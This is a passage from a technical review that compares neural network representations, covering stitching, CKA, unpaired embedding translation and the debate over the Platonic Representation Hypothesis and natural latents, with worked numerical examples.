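| Design | Forecasting error | Similarity to true system |
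|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.383 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent network | 0.010 | 0.91 |
| Transformer | 0.005 | 0.73 |
| Echo-state network | 0.010 | 0.34 |

The transformer was the most accurate, but it was about as similar to the true system as the perceptron, whose error was nearly 80 times as large. Across all seven systems, more accurate networks tended to be more similar to the true system, but not reliably. Perceptrons resembled other perceptrons on all seven systems, and recurrent networks resembled one another on all but one. Transformers tended to resemble the other designs less, most clearly on the chaotic systems.

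As a control, Kucukahmetler and colleagues gave a perceptron and the true Lorenz system different anchors. The correlation between their similarity tables was then close to zero however many anchors were used, whereas with shared anchors it averaged about 0.74 once there were at least 16. This rules out the possibility that any two similarity tables would look alike.

Passing the anchor control doesn't show that a network learned the agreement through training. The recurrent networks were already highly similar to the true system when training began, and on all but one system they stayed about as similar while their errors fell. The perceptrons behaved the same way on most systems. A network that has learned nothing can pass the anchor control if it roughly preserves the distances between its inputs, just as an untrained network can pass a test that shuffles inputs. Random weights don't guarantee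 this, as the echo-state network's score of 0.34 shows. The recurrent networks' similarity is therefore mostly evidence about their design. The transformers' low scores fit this reading, because a transformer has no running state that must follow the system from moment to moment. Kucukahmetler and colleagues likewise attribute the differences to architecture and caution that alignment doesn't mean a network has recovered the system's dynamics.

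They also joined encoders and decoders on the Lorenz system through 32 anchors. When both parts had the same basic design, using anchors instead of joining them directly cut the error from 1.66 to 0.38 for perceptrons and from 0.27 to 0.04 for transformers. Anchors did not help overall when the designs differed. For example, a transformer encoder with a perceptron decoder had an error of 2.02 with anchors and 1.54 without them. They could not include recurrent networks, because recurrent decoders need a hidden state that the other encoders don't produce.

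This is better evidence of a difference between architectures than most of the earlier comparisons, since every network was trained on the same data and several architectures forecast well. CKA and two other measures also grouped the networks by architecture. But those measures depend on distances or angles too, so they could all miss the same similarities. Svendsen and colleagues' language models looked nearly unrelated until whitening removed the stretches, and a whitened comparison or a trained linear stitch might also show the forecasting networks to be more alike.

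### Translation without paired inputs

Stitching by direct matching, CKA and relative representations all require knowing which activations in two networks belong to the same input. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method for translating between models that turn a text into a single vector. Unlike the other methods, it trains on one collection of vectors from each model without any information about which vectors correspond.

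The translator maps vectors from both models into a shared space and back out. During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, while the translator learns to produce vectors that the second network classifies as genuine. Two further requirements keep the translator from matching vectors to the wrong texts. A vector translated into the other model's space and back should return to where it started, and texts whose vectors were close together should stay close together. The translated vectors reached a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the target model's own vectors for the same texts.

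Translation without pairs can succeed only if two models arrange texts in a similar shape and that shape is irregular enough to have one best fit. Suppose the vectors for three texts are 3, 4 and 5 units apart in both models. Only one way of pairing the vectors across models preserves all three distances, so we can tell which text is which from the distances alone. If the vectors formed an equilateral triangle, all six pairings would fit equally well.

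Matching without pairs removes a weakness of the anchor method. With anchors, the experimenter pairs the red image with the image of a 0 as if they were the same input, and equally spaced clusters of colors and digits then agree perfectly. Without pairs, those clusters would fit together in six ways, and a method could find the right one only by luck. When vec2vec finds the right match among thousands of texts, the match must come from the arrangement of the vectors.

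The result does not explain why the models share an arrangement. They were mainly transformers trained for similar purposes on similar text, so their common training and design may have made them alike, and the result provides little evidence about networks with very different architectures. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because training one network to fool another is notoriously unstable, and because two collections of texts on different subjects would have different shapes even in the same model.

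## Whether networks of different kinds grow more alike as they improve

Most of the comparisons so far concern pairs of fully trained networks. If networks also became more alike as they improved, that would be better evidence that the structure of the world shapes what they learn. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they do. Under this hypothesis, networks with different training objectives and different data, including different kinds of data such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. An image and its caption are like two shadows of one event, and a network that models either well enough should recover the same structure behind both.

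In the Anna Karenina picture, good networks learn similar representations. The Platonic hypothesis adds that what they have in common is a model of the world, which makes it close to the natural abstraction hypothesis.

### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so networks that perform more tasks have fewer ways to differ. Larger networks are also more likely to be able to express the best solution, if there is one, and so more likely to reach the same one. Finally, training seems to favor simple fits to the data, which may keep large networks from using their extra capacity to fit the data in different ways. This last argument is weaker across architectures, because which fits are simple depends on the type of unit.

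They also prove convergence in an idealized world. The world is a sequence of discrete events, and each event produces exactly one image and one text, both different from those of every other event. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best representation $f$ satisfies

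$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

where $P(x_a, x_b)$ is the probability that a pair of nearby observations consists of $x_a$ and $x_b$. If each makes up 10% of observations, unrelated observations would form 1% of such pairs. If they actually form 4%, the inner product is $\log 4$, or about 1.39, plus the constant $c$.

Each image corresponds to one event and each event to one text, so these probabilities are the same for images and texts. An image network and a text network would therefore have the same Gram matrix, apart from a constant that centering removes, and their CKA would be exactly 1. The proof fails when one modality carries information that the other lacks. Huh and colleagues give two examples: the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, which is hard to convey in words, and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech,"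 which is hard to convey in a picture.

### Mutual nearest neighbors

To test the hypothesis on real networks, Huh and colleagues used mutual k-nearest-neighbor overlap (mKNN). If $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$ are the sets of the $k$ nearest neighbors of input $i$ in the two networks, the score is

$$\text{mKNN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_X(i) \cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

Suppose a vision network and a language network each place five inputs on a line, and take $k = 2$.

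| Input | Position, vision | Position, language | Nearest two, vision | Nearest two, language | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 | dog, horse | dog, car | 1/2 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | cat, horse | cat, car | 1/2 |
| Horse | 3 | 6.5 | dog, cat | car, truck | 0 |
| Car | 8 | 5 | truck, horse | horse, truck | 1 |
| Truck | 10 | 8.5 | car, horse | horse, car | 1 |

The average is 0.6, which is only slightly above the chance level for unrelated networks, $k/(n-1) = 0.5$.

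mKNN depends only on the order of the distances from each input, so squaring every distance would leave the score at 0.6. Rotating a representation doesn't change the score either, but stretching it or adding noise columns can.

Huh and colleagues chose this measure after CKA had shown only a "very weak trend", even within one modality. They argue that CKA is too strict for their purpose because it counts every pair of inputs, and two networks may not need to agree on exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates.

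### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, with $k = 10$. They counted how many of 19 other classification tasks each model solved, meaning that it reached at least 80% of the best model's performance. The more tasks a group of models solved, the more neighbors its members shared on average.

These models differed in training data as well as quality. Forty-nine of the 78 were 18-layer residual networks trained by one method on different sets of images, many of them synthetic. The strong models may resemble one another partly because they learned from natural photographs, while the weak ones learned from unusual images of various kinds.

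In their main experiment, Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. They gave each image to the vision model and its caption to the language model, computed mKNN for every pair of layers, again with $k = 10$, and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbors it shared with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP, which had been trained on images paired with text, scored highest, but its scores fell after further training to classify images.

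The highest scores were about 0.16, so an image and its caption shared, on average, between one and two of their ten nearest neighbors. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 shows strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain. The scores could fall short of 1 partly because a short caption omits most of what is in a picture. When the researchers wrote captions of different lengths for another set of images, longer captions gave higher scores.

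The vision and language models in this experiment were all transformers. The experiment therefore tests whether similar designs converge despite different data and objectives, and provides little evidence about whether different architectures do.

### Calibration and the trend in CKA

Reporting the highest score among many layer pairs inflates the measured similarity. These models also have up to eight times as many units as there were inputs, which inflates CKA. Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 204 pairs of vision and language models and corrected for the first problem by calibrating each pair's highest score against scores obtained with shuffled captions. The table shows how closely the scores tracked the language models' capability ranking.

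| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased linear CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| mKNN, 10 neighbors | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, 100 neighbors | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the apparent convergence in global geometry came mostly from the width and depth of the larger models. They propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks come to place the same inputs close together. This claim is weaker than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because networks with the same global geometry would also place the same inputs close together, but the reverse need not hold.

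The global agreement remained after calibration, with all 204 pairs scoring significantly above chance on both CKA and mKNN. Calibration weakened only the evidence that CKA grows with capability, though the correlation of 0.45 is still some way from zero. Huh and colleagues, whose case for convergence never depended much on CKA, saw only a very weak trend. The raw correlation of 0.86 is compatible with that, because a correlation measures how consistently two quantities rise together, not how steeply.

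Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in October with *From Plato to Aristotle*, arguing that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove a real trend. The calibration threshold comes from whichever layers score highest when the inputs are shuffled, and these may not be the layers that agree best when the inputs are correctly paired. In the following made-up example, each model has one layer that matches the other network and another that doesn't, and chance scores vary little from one shuffle to the next.

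| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| True CKA of the matching layer | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Its raw score, with a chance level of 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Chance level of the other layer | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Calibrated maximum | 0.26 | 0.18 |

The larger model agrees more with the other network, but its calibrated score is lower. Calibration still limits false positives, but calibrated scores can't be compared fairly between models whose highest chance levels differ.

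Shi and colleagues found this effect in practice. For the LLaMA-1 language models, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict the drop from each model's features without comparing models. LLaMA-1 came in only four sizes, so neither figure is precise. When they compared fixed layers, either halfway through the networks or at the end, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend. The loss of the trend in debiased CKA also fits their explanation. Debiasing already corrects each layer pair for width, so calibrating the search across layers probably caused most of that loss.

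Comparing fixed layers has its own drawback, because the middle of one network may not correspond to the middle of another. Still, after this reply, the fall from 0.86 to 0.45 no longer shows that global convergence is absent, because nobody has yet measured it well.

### A thousand neighbors or a million

The local agreement measured by mKNN survived calibration, but it may still be coarse. Among 1,024 inputs, an image's ten nearest neighbors are the closest 1% of the set, and some may have little in common with the image. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the original 1,024 images and captions but searched for their neighbors in much larger sets, with a million pairs from Wikipedia and 15 million from the wider web.

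In the larger sets, nearest neighbors were much closer in both models. The average cosine similarity between an image and its nearest neighbor in DINOv2 was 0.80 among the original images and 0.91 among a million. For captions in the language model OpenLLaMA, it rose from 0.50 to 0.76. But the two models' neighbors matched less often. With ten neighbors, their overlap fell from 0.135 in the original set to 0.008 among 15 million pairs. With a single neighbor, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Many of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that Koepke and colleagues had failed to remove.

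Koepke and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a car. In a small set, both models may choose the only other car. In a large set, they make different but reasonable choices. The vision model chooses a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model chooses a caption about the same make of car, whatever the angle.

The trend with capability also disappeared among a million pairs when the number of neighbors was kept at ten. When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of the set as neighbors, the overlap was about the same at every set size and the trend returned. They conclude that the original evidence, including the part that remained after calibration, concerns coarse categories.

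Shi and colleagues reply that keeping $k$ fixed in a larger set makes the test compare the networks at a finer scale, because the distance to the tenth neighbor shrinks as the set grows. They prove that the expected loss of overlap depends on how many of an input's neighbors in one network lie outside its neighborhood in the other. A drop in the score is therefore at least partly due to the finer scale.

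This is less of a disagreement than it seems, since Koepke and colleagues also describe a fixed $k$ as a finer test as the set grows. The more important question is whether the networks' failure at the fine scale is informative, and they have a good control for that. They enlarged the set in the same way for pairs of models from the same modality, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, and these pairs still agreed strongly. So the drop doesn't happen to every pair of networks in a large set.

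A calculation also shows that harmless stretching is not enough to explain such a drop. When one axis of a two-unit layer with evenly spread inputs is stretched by a factor of 3, an input's nearest neighbors change. Before the stretch, they lie inside a circle. Those it has after the stretch come from an ellipse in the original layer, of equal area and three times as long as it is wide. The circle and ellipse share two thirds of their area, so about two thirds of the neighbors stay the same, however many inputs there are. In a layer with more dimensions, that fraction can be much smaller, but it still levels off as the inputs get denser.

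Shi and colleagues conjecture that this holds for smooth changes in general, and that the overlap goes to zero only if one network separates inputs that the other places arbitrarily close together. They haven't proved this, and a decline over a few set sizes cannot establish what happens in the limit. But the condition is probably met with captions, because two different photographs can have the same caption. The language model must then give both the same representation, while a vision model can give them different ones.

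### Missing information or different organization

To test whether short captions caused the whole problem, Koepke and colleagues used photographs from the ImageNet validation set with captions of up to 500 words written by Google's Gemini model. Agreement between vision and language models rose with caption length up to 100–250 words and then stopped rising. Agreement between two vision models or two language models was high throughout.

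The size of the remaining gap depended on the measure. With CKA, agreement between vision and language models was 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models. With representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairs of inputs by distance in each network and correlates the two rankings, it was only 51–58%. CKA gives the most weight to the directions of highest variance, so this contrast suggests that the models agree mainly on a few large distinctions. When Koepke and colleagues reduced each representation to its top three components, RSA between vision and language was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 when they restored the rest. Adding the smaller components brought each model closer to its own full representation, so they weren't just noise.

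Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models both represent fine detail consistently but organize it differently. They argue that the two kinds of model have overlapping but distinct *Umwelten*, borrowing the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular animal perceives it.

One of their own results doesn't fit this conclusion well. Within single ImageNet classes, where the distinctions are finest, agreement reached 77–85% of the level between vision models, compared with 51–58% for all pairs together. With 1,000 classes, only about one pair of images in 1,000 comes from the same class, so the low overall figure almost entirely reflects how individual images relate to images of other classes. The networks do disagree, but not only about fine detail within categories.

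Missing information is also hard to rule out. A longer caption from the same captioning model may repeat itself or describe trivia and still omit the exact pose or texture that a vision model encodes. A plateau at 250 words shows that more text of this kind doesn't help, which is good but incomplete evidence that the models differ in how they organize information.

Koepke and colleagues raise a separate problem with the one-to-one pairing of images and captions. They used one dataset with 11 captions per image and another with 12 images per caption. As they added captions or images, mKNN fell, even when any caption or image from the right group counted as a match. They treat this as a limitation of the measure, because it can't distinguish disagreement between networks from a difference in how densely the two modalities cover the same content.

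### Newer models and other modalities

Huh and colleagues expected language models to keep growing more similar to vision models as they improved. To test this, Koepke and colleagues used the same 1,024 pairs as the original study to measure how similar 55 language models were to DINOv2. They then checked whether the newer models followed the line fitted to the models in the original study.

The result depended on the measure of language ability. For text prediction and a commonsense benchmark, the old line partly predicted the newer models' scores, explaining 49% and 30% of the variation. For four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, it predicted their scores worse than guessing the average would. The newer models were much better at the benchmarks than the older ones, but hardly more like DINOv2. Leaving out models given extra training for instructions or reasoning did not change this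 conclusion.

A plateau could mean either that convergence has reached its limit or that DINOv2 has reached its own. Larger versions of DINOv2 showed the same plateau, but all these vision models came from one family, and nobody has yet repeated the test with vision and language models that improve together.

Results on video hint that a weak model can keep measured similarity from rising as the other model improves. Gröger and colleagues compared language models with four sizes of a video model. Calibrated mKNN increased with language ability only for the two larger sizes, and calibrated CKA showed no trend. Koepke and colleagues, using a different video model, found only a slight increase for video and none for audio, although the audio captions were very short. As with images, the overlap at a small fixed $k$ fell when they enlarged the set of samples.

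### Links and distances

Gröger and colleagues' contrast between local and global agreement changed both the scale of the comparison and the kind of information compared. mKNN depends only on which inputs are neighbors, while CKA depends on how similar all the inputs are to one another. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two changes by comparing links and distances, each at a local and a global scale.

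They use mKNN for local links and the minimum spanning tree for global links. The minimum spanning tree is the set of $n-1$ links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. In the five-input example, the vision network's tree links cat to dog, dog to horse, horse to car and car to truck. The language network's tree links cat to dog, dog to car, car to horse and horse to truck. Two of the four links are the same, so the overlap is 0.5. If the inputs of one network were shuffled, each of its links would be equally likely to fall on any of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the expected overlap is $2/n$, or 0.4 for five inputs and about 0.002 for 1,024.

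To bring in distances, You and colleagues give each shared link a weight,

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_X - \log d_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are the lengths of the link in the two networks, each divided by a typical large distance in that network. The weight is 1 if the lengths are equal. If they differ by 10%, it is 0.91 with $\tau = 1$ but only 0.00007 with $\tau = 0.01$.

After calibration, agreement on links generally increased with model capability, both for neighbors and for trees. As You and colleagues made $\tau$ smaller, agreement weakened and the trend flattened at both scales. They found the same pattern for video and text, and with another definition of distance. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related, globally as well as locally, but much less on how far apart those inputs are.

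The finding about distances is better evidence for this point than the earlier result from Gröger and colleagues, who used RBF CKA with a very small bandwidth and found hardly any agreement beyond chance. If the bandwidth is a tenth of the typical distance between inputs, even two inputs half that typical distance apart have a similarity of only about 0.000004, so the comparison includes almost nothing except each input's similarity to itself. The weights of You and colleagues avoid this problem, but their strictest setting, $\tau = 0.0001$, has the opposite one, because a mismatch of just 0.1% reduces the weight of a link to about 0.00005. Two copies of one architecture with different random starts would probably fail that test too, so the intermediate settings are more informative.

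Shi and colleagues dispute the claim about global links. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbor, so it holds a lot of local information. If one of these links were missing, adding it would close a loop, and removing that input's other link in the loop would make the tree shorter. On the vision and language models that Shi and colleagues studied, about 88% of the shared links were nearest-neighbor links, so the overlap of the trees mostly measures the same thing as mKNN with $k = 1$. In the five-input example, the link between cat and dog is a nearest-neighbor link in both networks. The link between horse and car joins two separate groups in the vision network, and only links like that give information about its global structure.

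Vision and language models shared more of these other links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the number grows with model size. The trees are therefore evidence of some global agreement on links, but not yet of convergence.

### Criteria of different strength

Shi and colleagues use these disputes to argue for a general framework in which an alignment criterion specifies which relation among the inputs to compare, how much mismatch to tolerate, and the procedure, including the number of inputs, the choice of layers and any calibration. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of networks that meets it also meets the other. Networks with identical distances also rank those distances in the same order, and networks with the same ranking also have the same neighbors, but neither implication holds in reverse. Neighbor sets and spanning trees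 don't determine each other, so neither gives a stronger criterion. Such an ordering is called a lattice if, for any two criteria, there is a weakest criterion at least as strong as both and a strongest criterion at most as strong as both.

One of the two parts of the Lattice Representation Hypothesis is that the set of criteria two networks meet describes what they share, and that the studies conflict because they use different criteria. This is closer to a definition than a prediction, but it helps explain the dispute. For example, the idealized proof by Huh and colleagues implies agreement on all distances, which is at the top of the lattice, while their evidence comes from neighbor overlap, which is near the bottom.

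The other part is a testable claim that the training procedure, the objective, the amount of data and the type of model determine which criteria independently trained networks reliably meet. In a small theoretical model, Shi and colleagues prove that two learners with different objectives agree on the order of distances but not on the distances themselves, because each learns the same relation through a different increasing function. For example, one might represent three distances as 1, 2 and 3, and the other as 1, 4 and 9. This may explain why real networks agree more on neighbors than on distances, but several of the theory's predictions failed for trained networks that did not satisfy its assumptions.

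Some points in the dispute now seem settled. Separately trained vision and language models share far more neighbors than chance would produce, and in the original study the better language models shared more. Both results held after calibration. The agreement is clearly partial, because in large sets of images and captions, vision and language models have mostly different close neighbors, while models of the same modality still agree.

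We don't yet know whether global geometry converges at all, because the answer depends on which layers are compared. The plateau among newer language models could reflect a limit on convergence or a limit of the vision models they are compared with. We also don't know how much of the fine-scale disagreement would disappear if text and images carried the same information. The models that agree are mostly transformers trained on overlapping internet data, so their shared design and data could explain much of their similarity.

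### World models with different image encoders

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (August 2026) measures both neighbor overlap and stitching on the same seven world models. Each model has a frozen image encoder followed by a predictor, a six-layer transformer that learns to predict the encoder's features for the next moment from earlier features and actions. The models differ only in the encoder. Four use different sizes of DINOv2, one uses SigLIP (trained on images paired with text), one uses MAE (a vision transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of images), and one uses an 18-layer residual network, a different type of network from the others.

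The researchers trained the predictors in five simulated environments and measured mKNN between each predictor and a fixed reference, the finished predictor with the smallest DINOv2. The table shows how the overlap changed and how often each model planned successfully in three of the environments.

| Encoder | Overlap with reference | Maze | Pushing an object | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, smallest | reference | 100% | 90% | 90% |
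| DINOv2, largest | high from the start | 74% | 88% | 92% |
| SigLIP | rose in most environments | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| MAE | rose in most environments | 88% | 72% | 56% |
| Residual network | stayed low | 76% | 26% | 30% |

The predictors could have inherited their agreement from the encoders, which already shared some neighbors. To test this, the researchers compared the overlap between encoders with the overlap between predictors after one and ten rounds of training. The overlap usually fell at first and then often recovered, but the predictors generally did not become more like their own encoders as it recovered. Learning the same task therefore probably created some of the agreement. The overlap did not keep rising steadily when training continued for up to 50 rounds.

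The residual network's low overlap could be due to its architecture or its poor planning. In the maze, it planned about as well as the largest DINOv2 model and still had the lowest overlap, so poor planning can't be the whole explanation. But it was a single, small network, and its encoder also differed from the others in size and training. All seven predictors also had the same design, so the study shows only that one architecture can learn different representations from different inputs.

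The stitching tests joined layers of two frozen predictors with a small trained nonlinear network and measured how well the hybrid could plan. Several pairs of strong planners kept most of their performance. These hybrids need only the information that planning requires, while mKNN depends on everything that affects the distances between states. The two methods broadly agree among the models with transformer encoders, which makes it less likely that the similarity is an artifact of either one.

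## What the scores show about shared abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis concerns shared information. Stitching penalties and CKA scores measure something narrower, so they count as evidence only once we know what the hypothesis predicts about them.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell make this idea precise. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latents (variables an agent infers rather than observes directly). A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions.

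- Mediation: given $\Lambda$, the two parts are independent, so $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

Temperature is their standard example. Measuring either of two distant chunks of a gas at equilibrium reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the exact motions of the molecules in one chunk provide no information about those in the other. Each condition is easy to meet alone, since a complete copy of $X_1$ satisfies mediation and a constant satisfies redundancy. For a given pair of parts, there may be no latent that meets both.

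The central theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. Suppose Bob's latent satisfies mediation and Alice's satisfies redundancy. Then $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given Bob's latent, and Alice's latent equals both $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$. Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so fixing Bob's latent also fixes Alice's. If both latents are natural, the argument works in both directions, so each latent is a function of the other.

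No weaker condition gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, since each satisfies mediation. Alice's latent can be a function of each one alone only if it satisfies redundancy.

The theorem also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider flipping a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips. The majority result of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same majority. Seeing the second batch leaves, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit for someone who knows nothing.

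Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal reasons to expect neural networks to learn natural latents, though the theorem doesn't show that they do. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so it is useful to a system with limited capacity that predicts one part of the world from another. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, so tracking it is useful to a system that has to keep working when any single input is lost.

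None of this involves distances between inputs. Suppose a gas can have four temperatures, and Alice stores them as 1, 2, 3 and 4 while Bob stores them as 2, 4, 1 and 3. Both latents are natural, and a lookup table translates either into the other. But the two lists have zero correlation, so their linear CKA is 0, and the best linear map from one to the other is a constant. Real networks are unlikely to use a code as scrambled as Bob's, because their later layers would have trouble decoding it. Still, the hypothesis predicts mutual recoverability, where each network's version of a particular summary determines the other's. This doesn't require the two versions to have the same geometry or the rest of the two layers to agree.

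| Method | What a high score shows about recoverability | Recoverable information it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear stitching on the task loss | The sender supplies enough for the receiver to do the task, in one direction | Anything the receiver doesn't use, or that only a nonlinear map can translate |
| CKA | If the score is close to 1, a rotation and rescaling recover most of the variance in both directions | Anything in low-variance directions, or in directions that one network stretches or bends |
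| Relative representations | The same angles to the anchors serve both networks, at least for the task or retrieval test used | Anything in vector lengths, or in directions that one network stretches or shifts |

None of the three methods tests mediation or redundancy, which would require splitting each input into parts and checking whether the parts are independent given some variable and whether that variable can be recovered from each part. In a forum exchange, one researcher described a rough attempt at this with image-generating networks. Non-adjacent patches of an image depended on the same few directions in the generator's input and were otherwise roughly independent. Two separately trained generators also roughly agreed on how a given image could change. These results bear more directly on the hypothesis than any similarity score does, but they are informal, and the generators were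 trained on the same data.

### Recurrent networks with different geometry

A network's architecture can change its geometry without changing the summary it uses. For *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three tasks. The networks had four architectures, from a plain recurrent network to gated ones such as the LSTM, which control what enters and leaves their memory. They also varied in activation function, width, regularization and random initialization.

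In the simplest task, each of three input channels occasionally sends a pulse of +1 or −1, and each of three outputs must hold the value of the latest pulse on its channel. Once every channel has sent a pulse, the latest values on the three channels are a natural latent between the past inputs and the correct outputs from then on. This means that they can be determined from either the past inputs or the correct outputs alone, and that once they are known, the past inputs don't further help predict the outputs. A network that performs the task well must therefore store these values in some form, whatever its design.

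Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the networks' geometry with SVCCA, the variant of canonical correlation analysis that first drops low-variance components. Networks clustered clearly by design and by activation function, and CKA showed similar clustering. The researchers then located each network's fixed points, the states it stays in when no pulse arrives. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of stored values, arranged roughly like the corners of a cube. Between them were unstable fixed points from which the network moved toward one corner or another. They recorded each network's transitions as a graph, and the graphs were very similar across designs.

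The similarity scores alone would not have revealed that the networks store the same three values and switch between them in the same way. Stretching alone could explain a low CKA, but SVCCA mostly ignores stretching and still separated the designs, so the networks must also differ in other ways. For instance, two networks might take different paths between the corners.

In another task, which required adding up one of two noisy inputs, trained and untrained ReLU networks were on average more similar to each other than to tanh networks. The scores on this task depended more on the activation function than on whether the network had been trained.

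The structure of the fixed points was not completely universal either. In the adding task it still clustered by activation function, and the gated networks spread the running sum over many directions while the plain networks used one. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points, less than 10% of the total, which makes the rest look somewhat more uniform. The tasks were also so small that they nearly determined the solution, since storing three binary values requires eight states. The study is good evidence that networks can share a summary despite a low geometric score, but much weaker evidence that networks trained on rich data would learn the same summaries.

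### Agreement that comes from labels or data

Networks can agree because of the labels experimenters chose, even when those labels don't match natural categories. Suppose a dataset contains ten kinds of animal in equal numbers, and someone assigns each kind one of five labels at random, giving cats and frogs the same label. Two networks learn these labels perfectly, and each places all the images with one label at a single point, with the five points equally far apart. Their CKA is 1, both before and after calibration, and either network can be stitched to the other. Yet both networks group cats with frogs only because the random labels did.

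Now suppose the second network learned a different random pairing, with no pair in common with the first. Of all pairs of images, one in five shares a label within each network and one in ten shares a label in both, compared with one in 25 if the groupings were independent. The score is

$$\frac{1/10 - 1/25}{1/5 - 1/25} = 0.375$$

The drop from 1 to 0.375 is due entirely to the labels. The remaining 0.375 reflects a real similarity, because both networks still group images of the same kind of animal.

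Training data can have the same effect without labels. If most photographs of cows are taken in fields, two networks trained on those photographs may both merge cows with grass. Researchers would have to vary data and architecture separately to find out where agreement comes from. The next table shows which pairs should agree under three simple explanations.

| Pair of networks | World's structure | Shared data | Shared architecture |
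|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, same data | high | high | high |
| Same architecture, different data | high | low | high |
| Different architecture, same data | high | high | low |
| Different architecture, different data | high | low | low |
| Same architecture, untrained | low | low | high |

Real scores would reflect a mixture, so an experimenter would train several networks of each kind and estimate how much each change lowers the score. The fourth row matters most for the natural abstraction hypothesis. A fair test needs two datasets that cover the same part of the world but come from independent sources. Random halves of one collection aren't enough, because both reflect the habits of whoever assembled it. The architectures should differ in type of unit or layer, not just in size, and the networks should perform about equally well. All comparisons should use test inputs from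 a third source.

The earlier comparisons cover parts of this design. Bansal and colleagues trained networks with the same architecture on separate halves of one dataset, CIFAR-10. Kucukahmetler and colleagues compared forecasting networks with different architectures, but all of them learned from the same simulated systems.

### Whether the same function requires the same representation

Two networks can compute the same function while representing their inputs differently, so similarity scores can reveal differences that a comparison of outputs would miss. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows this for networks with two linear layers. Such a network computes $\hat y = W_2 W_1 x$, and its hidden representation is $W_1 x$. As in the first section, any invertible linear map $Q$ can be applied to the hidden representation without changing the output if the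 next layer undoes it, because $(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1) = W_2 W_1$. Braun and colleagues derive the full set of optimal solutions, including those in which the hidden layer also carries information irrelevant to the task. The hidden representations can take almost any form, and for a task about items in a hierarchy, they constructed an optimal network whose hidden representations form the outline of an elephant.

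Solutions with the smallest possible sum of squared weights all have the same table of similarities between inputs, which depends only on the training data. Any two such networks therefore have a CKA of 1.

Suppose a network must output its two inputs unchanged. If both weight matrices are the identity, the squared weights add up to 4. If the first layer stretches one direction by 3 and the second layer shrinks it back, the sum is $9 + 1 + 1/9 + 1 \approx 11.1$. A rotation followed by its reverse still gives 4, so minimizing the sum of squared weights rules out stretches and leaves only rotations and reflections.

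Braun and colleagues also found that noise in the weights pushes networks toward such solutions. Noise in the inputs doesn't, because it passes through the product $W_2 W_1$, which is the same for every $Q$. In the example, if the inputs are uncorrelated with a variance of 1, a little independent noise in every weight causes an error proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so the stretched network's error is about 2.8 times as large. Simulations with nonlinear networks supported these conclusions.

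In these linear networks, a linear stitch between any two optimal solutions has no penalty on the training data, even if one of them is the elephant solution. The output is a linear function of each hidden layer, so there is always a matrix that maps one network's activations to activations from which the receiver produces the right output. Low CKA between two such networks shows that they are not both minimal in the same sense, but does not indicate whether they compute the same thing.

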